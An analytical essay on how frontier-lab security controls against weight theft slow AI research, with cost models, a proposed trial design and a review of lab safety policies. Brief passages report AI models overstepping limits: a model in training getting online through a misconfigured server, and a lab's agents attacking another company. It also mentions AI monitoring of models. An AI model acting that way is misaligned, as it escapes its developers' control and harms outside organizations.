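Suppose a line of research consists of ten experiments, each of which takes five working days and depends on the result of the one before. The research takes 50 working days. Requiring a two-day approval before each experiment stretches that to 70, so progress is 29% slower. A timesheet might show no lost time, because the researcher can do other work during the waits. Extra chips wouldn't help, since nobody can start the fourth experiment before seeing the result of the third.

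Whether the lab as a whole slows by 29% depends on how much its projects rely on each other's results. If it runs 50 separate lines of research, its staff can work on one while they wait on another, and the lab loses little output. But if the next model depends on one long chain of results, any delay to that chain delays the model by the same amount.

Redwood Research also distinguishes serial from parallel labour. Making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because faster workers also get through dependent steps sooner. Redwood's exponent of 0.55 is for speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time to use it. Most people would expect that lab to discover much less. The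 argument appeals to intuition, but a lab that waits days for approval to run experiments is a mild version of the one they describe.

If researchers' speed matters more than their number, limiting who has access may slow progress less than making everyone wait. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises effective labour by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Then removing 30% of the researchers lowers effective labour by 16% and progress by 9%, whereas slowing all of them by 30% lowers progress by 16%. This assumes that the lab removes typical researchers; it would lose more if it shut out the people with the best ideas.

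### How far behind the lab falls

Under the break-even rule for accepting a slowdown, a lab loses more of its lead every month the slowdown lasts. A 16% slowdown therefore shortens the lead by about two months after one year and a total of about four months after two years. Whether the loss keeps growing after that depends on what drives progress in the long run.

In many economic models, new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so steady progress requires ever more research. A lab that loses 16% of its research effort does as much research as its rival did some months earlier. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. If labour stays constant and *a* = 0.5, total research effort grows by 73% a year, and making up a 16% loss takes about four months of growth. In these models, the gap between the two labs would widen for a while and then settle at around four months.

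*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models growth in the length of tasks that AI can do as proportional to growth in compute. A permanent 10% overhead on training chips lowers compute once and doesn't change how fast it grows. If compute triples every year, the overhead sets training back by a little over a month.

If AI speeds up its own development, the gap doesn't level off. A lab that progresses more slowly gets its next AI research assistant later, which slows it again. If this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the lag of a lab with a 16% slowdown stays at about 16% of the elapsed time, however long the race lasts. Each month of delay also contains more progress than the one before.

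METR's findings fit this second picture better. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. One year of acceleration is limited evidence, but a lab would still be unwise to adopt strict rules in the hope that its lost lead will level off at four months.

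### When AI agents do the research

Automation makes some security measures much less burdensome. Limits on how many people may access the weights slow research because hundreds of people want access. If AI agents write and run most experiments, far fewer people need that access, and fewer have to work on an isolated network or in a windowless room.

When AI does part of the research, the work that still needs a person matters more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a bottleneck when agents can help with only some parts of the research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves, unless a rule requiring two people to approve an action deliberately keeps some of them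 human.

For example, an approval requirement might add a four-hour wait to an iteration that involves 36 hours of routine work and four hours of human judgement.

| Who does the work | Hours per iteration | Hours with the wait | Fall in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 40 | 44 | 9% |
| Agents do the routine work ten times faster | 7.6 | 11.6 | 34% |
| Agents also do nine-tenths of the judging, ten times faster | 4.4 | 8.4 | 48% |
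| The same, but only one iteration in ten needs approval | 4.4 | 4.8 on average | 8% |

Once AI agents do most of the work, the same wait nearly halves the pace of research, unless the lab designs the system so that agents rarely need a person's approval.

The steps that need approval may be the ones AI speeds up least. In one version of his model, Kwa assumes that AI gives a much smaller boost to writing code in which mistakes would do serious harm. In that version, when agents make low-stakes code about 23 times faster to write, they make high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. Code that can reach a frontier model's weights is surely high-stakes, so nearly all of a lab's remaining delays might be in the work that security covers.

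Automation also changes how much a loss of chips slows progress. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a lab that loses computing power also loses labour. Whitfill and Wu define research labour as human labour plus the number of AI copies that the available compute can run. In a lab where people do the research, a 10% loss of compute slows progress by 5% at *a* = 0.5. In a fully automated lab, the same loss cuts both compute and labour by 10%, so progress slows by 10%.

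The most damaging mistake would be to keep researchers from using their AI assistants. If agents make each researcher 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimates, a security rule that removed them would cut labour by 60% and slow progress by 37% at *a* = 0.5. Redwood Research's guess for the spring of 2026 was lower, about 1.55 times, which gives a 20% slowdown. Both slowdowns are larger than the one from losing 30% of researchers' time, and the loss grows as the assistants improve. This is a strong reason for the SL5 draft to let labs use their models inside the isolated network as well as develop them there.

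### How to measure the slowdown

A lab could replace most of these assumptions with measurements by introducing a new control to a few teams at a time. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. For example, twelve teams could work as usual for two months while the lab records what they do. Then three teams chosen at random start using the restricted interface. Three more join at the start of each month after that, and the study ends after eight months. The teams that haven't switched yet show what would have happened without the control.

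Comparing a lab's pace before and after it adds a security control would be misleading because AI research is speeding up anyway. If a lab's pace doubles over a year, it rises by about 6% a month. After about three months, a control that slows research by 16% would seem to have had no effect, because the teams would be back at their old speed, even though they would still be slower than they would have been without the control.

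The lab should record at least three things for every team:

- **Iteration time**, from the idea to the decision about what to do next, with separate entries for working, waiting for approval and waiting for chips.
- **Experiments finished**, sorted by whether they used frontier weights, a smaller model or no model at all.
- **Results**, such as how many ideas went into the next training run, or how much compute a team needed to reach a fixed score.

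The effect on how much a lab learns is the most important and the hardest to record. Researchers may respond to a slow approval process by choosing easier experiments, so that they finish as many as before but the lab learns less. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change them by close to a factor of ten, so a lab is unlikely to detect a 10% slowdown in its overall rate of improvement. It has a better chance of detecting a slowdown if a panel judges narrower results without knowing which teams worked under the security control.

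People are bad at judging how much their own speed has changed, so asking researchers how much slower they feel would be an easier but unreliable way to measure the slowdown. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them about 20% slower. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. That month METR also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey as evidence about acceleration, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Researchers who resent a new security rule could easily overestimate how much it slows them by blaming it for unrelated delays.

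The trial also needs to record the work that researchers don't do. When METR tried to repeat its productivity study, 30 to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks where AI would have helped most. Researchers under a strict control might similarly drop the experiments it makes hardest, or pass them to a colleague on a team that hasn't switched. Each team should list its planned experiments before it learns when it will switch, so that the lab can count how many the team never runs.

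AI agents' logs already contain much of the record, including when an agent asked for approval and when it could continue. METR has tested a similar method on 5,305 transcripts of coding agents from seven of its technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, so the method is still rough, but measuring waiting times from logs doesn't require such an estimate.

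If the number of experiments a team finishes varies by about 30% from month to month, a trial with twelve teams could at best measure the average change to within about 12 percentage points either way. It would probably detect a fall of 16% but could easily miss one of 5%. Iteration times would give a more precise estimate, because each team completes many iterations a month.

Some effects only appear when everyone has switched to the new system. The first three teams will get quick approvals because nobody else is in the queue, and other teams will look more productive because they can use the chips those three leave idle. The lab should watch whether waits get longer as each group joins, and keep recording for several months after the last one. By then, some of the early delay may have gone because researchers have learned the system and engineers have fixed the tools that broke.

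Labs may be reluctant to publish a study comparing teams with and without a security control, since rivals could learn from the raw data what the labs are working on and how fast. Labs could instead publish just the ratio of the teams' output. For instance, a competitor would learn almost nothing about a lab's methods from reading that a restricted interface cut the number of finished frontier experiments by 12%.

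## Whether speed or money holds the labs back

Until a lab publishes such a comparison, outsiders have to infer what holds the labs back mostly from how the labs behave. If money were the barrier, the richest labs would be the first to buy strict security. Labs held back by lost speed would instead adopt even expensive measures if researchers barely noticed them, and would put off disruptive ones however rich the labs became.

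A complete SL5 system is a poor test of whether speed or money holds the labs back, because it is both expensive and disruptive. Measures that are only expensive or only disruptive are better tests.

### What an SL5 facility would cost

Nevo gives one of the few public figures for the cost of strict security, "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities. Anthropic could probably afford that. It raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $30 billion facility would take 37% of that money, though a $90 billion one would cost more than Anthropic raised.

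Nevo's figure may overstate what a lab would have to pay for security. It doesn't separate the cost of protection from the cost of an ordinary data centre, and a lab would buy most of the chips anyway. Nevo also wants the government to lead construction and own the facilities, starting with small pilots that only run finished models.

But a lab that can afford strict security may still care about the price, because spending $10 billion on shielded buildings leaves $10 billion less for chips, which slows research. Labs can also buy back lost speed. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, a lab that lost 30% of its researchers' time could return to its old pace by buying 43% more research compute. If it normally spent a hypothetical $20 billion a year on research compute, the extra compute would cost $8.6 billion a year, or about $34 billion over four years.

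On those numbers, the lost speed costs about as much as the facility. The distinction between speed and money is therefore less clear than it sounds, at least while labs can buy more chips. It is clearest for delays that more chips can't fix, such as waiting for approvals in a long chain of experiments where each depends on the one before.

Anthropic has had the money from its offering for only a few weeks, so its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with $81 billion. Google is a better test, since it was rich long before the other labs.

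### What the labs have promised

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends a minimum security level for models with each of five dangerous capabilities. The levels roughly follow RAND's. Level 2+ is SL2 with some added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | What Google writes about innovation |
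|---|---|---|
| Help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Nothing |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but the "costs to innovation" of higher security are "likely not warranted" |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | The harm is slow and society can defend itself, which counts against measures with large innovation costs |
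| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 | The model matters less than the system around it, which counts against even stricter levels |
| Fully automate AI research | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, so strict security is right despite "substantial innovation costs" |

Four of the five explanations mention innovation, and none mentions the price of security. This fits the view that speed matters more than money, although "innovation" is vague. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote of "fostering access and innovation" when describing an earlier version, so the concern could include outsiders' access to models as well as Google's own research speed.

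Google also keeps its commitments flexible. It writes that the whole field must take on level 4, and it may judge weaker security adequate if other companies apply the same security to similar models. It adopts RAND's goals without promising the specific measures, so it could claim level 3 without capping the number of people who run code on the weights. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new 2+ level but criticizes the limited external accountability.

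Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised more than the company does now, describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The same revision narrowed what counted as adequate by no longer requiring ASL-3 protections to stop sophisticated insiders. Rules against insiders restrict researchers most, so the change probably spared Anthropic some disruption. Anthropic gave a different reason, that few employees could steal a model and that someone trying to make a bioweapon was more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights.

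The bigger change came in February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short. Now it starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". At that threshold, the company itself plans to complete "moonshot" security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

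Anthropic's remaining promises to slow down depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain the risk. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong protections and it doesn't. If a single competitor adopts a better measure at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

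These conditions make good sense if Anthropic's main problem is falling behind rivals, but little sense if it is paying for security, because a rival's progress doesn't change the price of security. The company also admits that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

OpenAI has applied a stricter rule to itself. It promised in its *Preparedness Framework* that a model with a "Critical" capability would need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out such a capability in Astra, then unreleased. It tightened its controls, including the protection and encryption of weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

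OpenAI therefore accepted a delay partly to protect weights, and didn't wait for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how much of the delay came from guarding weights and how much from isolating the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August 18. A new version that made this rule depend on what competitors do would be good evidence that the delay hurt OpenAI.

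### Expensive measures and disruptive ones

The labs' behaviour is more mixed than their policies. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since the labs have published few costs.

| Measure | Cost in money or chips | Cost in researchers' time | What the labs have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks, staff who look for insider threats, round-the-clock incident response | Moderate | Low | Google lists them as examples for level 2+ |
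| AI monitoring of frontier models at work | High | Low, apart from false alarms | OpenAI expanded it in the summer of 2026 |
| Attack tests by outside experts and AI models | Low for a rich lab | Low | OpenAI ran and planned several in the autumn of 2026 |
| Limits on who may discuss a project | Low | High | OpenAI introduced them by 2024 |
| Frontier training without live internet | Moderate | High | OpenAI adopted it in the autumn of 2026 |
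| Weights on an isolated network | High | High | Anthropic is testing prototypes |

Labs accept expensive measures that don't interfere with researchers' work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work took up half of a lab's chips, the monitoring would need another 10%.

Attack tests can be much cheaper. OpenAI's AI agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to probe its new training environment. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million. In November 2026 OpenAI announced another round with the security company Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. A lab's own researchers can keep working during such a test, although fixing the weaknesses it finds may disrupt them.

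OpenAI adopted two of the disruptive measures in the table, which labs would have avoided if speed were all that mattered. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy called "information tenting". Under this policy, only employees cleared for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could discuss it in shared office space while the company was developing it in 2024. Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, and one described access as all or nothing. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting "frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration".

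These accounts seem to come from a single Financial Times report of July 2025, and neither gives a figure for the lost time. Tenting also protects ideas more than weights. But it costs almost no money to introduce and hinders researchers every day, so a lab that put speed first should have been slow to adopt it.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to tighten its security. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, it had been doing so since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, which tenting wouldn't have prevented. Still, the episode suggests that a lab will accept slower collaboration when it thinks a competitor is taking its work.

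The break-in at Hugging Face led to much more disruption. After its two-week pause in some training, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the middle of August. Then in September a model in training got online through a misconfigured server. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until October 1. Its frontier models now train on a saved copy of the web. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to September 2, but Constantin's date of September 20 fits an 11-day pause better.)

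The two pauses add up to about 25 of the 92 days from July through September. OpenAI lost a good deal of time on its most valuable training, but its other research continued, so it lost less than 27% of the quarter's progress. It is also keeping the ban on live internet access until it has better safeguards. OpenAI says full isolation isn't possible yet because its tests still need some outside connections.

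OpenAI was containing its own models and had strong reasons to be seen doing so. Its agents had attacked another company, and it informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. A state that copied a lab's weights would try to hide it, so the lab would feel far less pressure.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic accepted some disruption when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. When two leading labs tighten their rules within weeks of each other, neither falls as far behind as it would if it acted alone.

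These cases suggest that labs will slow down when the danger threatens their own business or has already become public. Slower research does hurt labs, and weak incentives help explain why they seldom accept it just to keep states from stealing weights.

### Preparing without slowing down

Daily research speed is an even weaker explanation for slow preparation, because most researchers can work as before until a lab activates SL5. If speed were the only barrier, a rich lab would be well into its preparations by now.

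Anthropic has built prototypes, and the SL5 Task Force has worked with frontier labs. But RAND published its security levels in 2024, and in February 2026 Karnofsky still wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that state-proof protection might require a pause of years, so Anthropic can't have had much of that protection ready. Something other than the daily burden on researchers must have held the preparations back.

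Missing technology is partly what holds the labs back. Anthropic's official announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's judgement that protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. Nevo wrote that the United States would be years away from being able to protect its AI systems against states even if national security suddenly depended on it. The government has withheld some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, and other parts of that technology still need basic research. Some leading labs' software has billions of lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw.

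Slow construction adds to the wait, but it also gives labs a reason to start early. If construction time were a lab's only concern, the lab would already be building.

Most SL3 measures are rules and software, such as approvals, restricted interfaces and fewer copies of the weights, so missing hardware and slow construction explain little of the delay below SL4. If labs are still working on SL3, as outsiders believe, the likelier causes are disruption, weak incentives and a shortage of people who can build the interfaces.

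A shortage of security staff could affect every level, and money only partly solves it. A lab can hire an expert away from a rival by paying more, but the rival then has a vacancy. Vetting is another obstacle, and Nevo thinks strict screening may require changes to employment law. AI could ease the shortage, and OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon.

A lab might also hesitate because it doubts that SL5 would work. Google raises a related doubt, that its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. This doubt is reasonable when the concern is terrorists, who could steal from whichever lab has the weakest protection, but less so when it is a lab's own lead, which good security protects even if every other lab is careless.

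Labs may also think they don't need strict security yet. Google recommends levels 3 and 4 only for AI that substantially speeds up or automates AI research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for AI that can transform AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Waiting was reasonable when such AI seemed far off, but Anthropic has met its threshold for AI research and can no longer use that argument.

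### Facts that would tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and labs keep most of the relevant facts private. Some observations would still help.

| Main barrier | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Lost speed | A lab builds a strict system, tests it, and leaves it off until its rivals have one |
| Money | Preparation speeds up soon after a lab raises capital or gets a subsidy |
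| Scarce staff | Security jobs stay open for months despite very high pay |
| Missing hardware | Labs order protected chips early and use the protection as soon as it works |
| Construction time | Work on secure buildings is already under way, with completion dates |
| Weak incentives | Security improves after public incidents or new liability laws, and rarely after models become more dangerous |
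| Doubt that SL5 works | Labs commit to it after a prototype survives attacks by a government's best hackers |

The best evidence so far points to weak incentives, because OpenAI made its biggest changes after public incidents. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Astra's hacking ability became apparent at around the same time. If Anthropic starts building secure facilities in the next year, now that it has $81 billion, money probably mattered more than people close to the labs believed.

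The labs' own explanations deserve some suspicion because speed is a convenient reason to give. A company that says it would fall behind less careful rivals makes its weak security sound responsible. Admitting to a shortage of security staff would be embarrassing and would help attackers, and a company that has just raised $81 billion would struggle to claim that it can't afford better security. After a public incident, a lab may instead benefit from emphasizing the burden of its security. OpenAI had a reason to stress the "great cost and delays" of its new controls, since they showed that it was taking the problem seriously.

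Spending commitments would be more convincing evidence of whether speed or money holds the labs back. GovAI suggested that Anthropic promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would barely slow researchers, so a lab worried only about losing speed should find it easy to make. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to fund its moonshot security projects but didn't name an amount.
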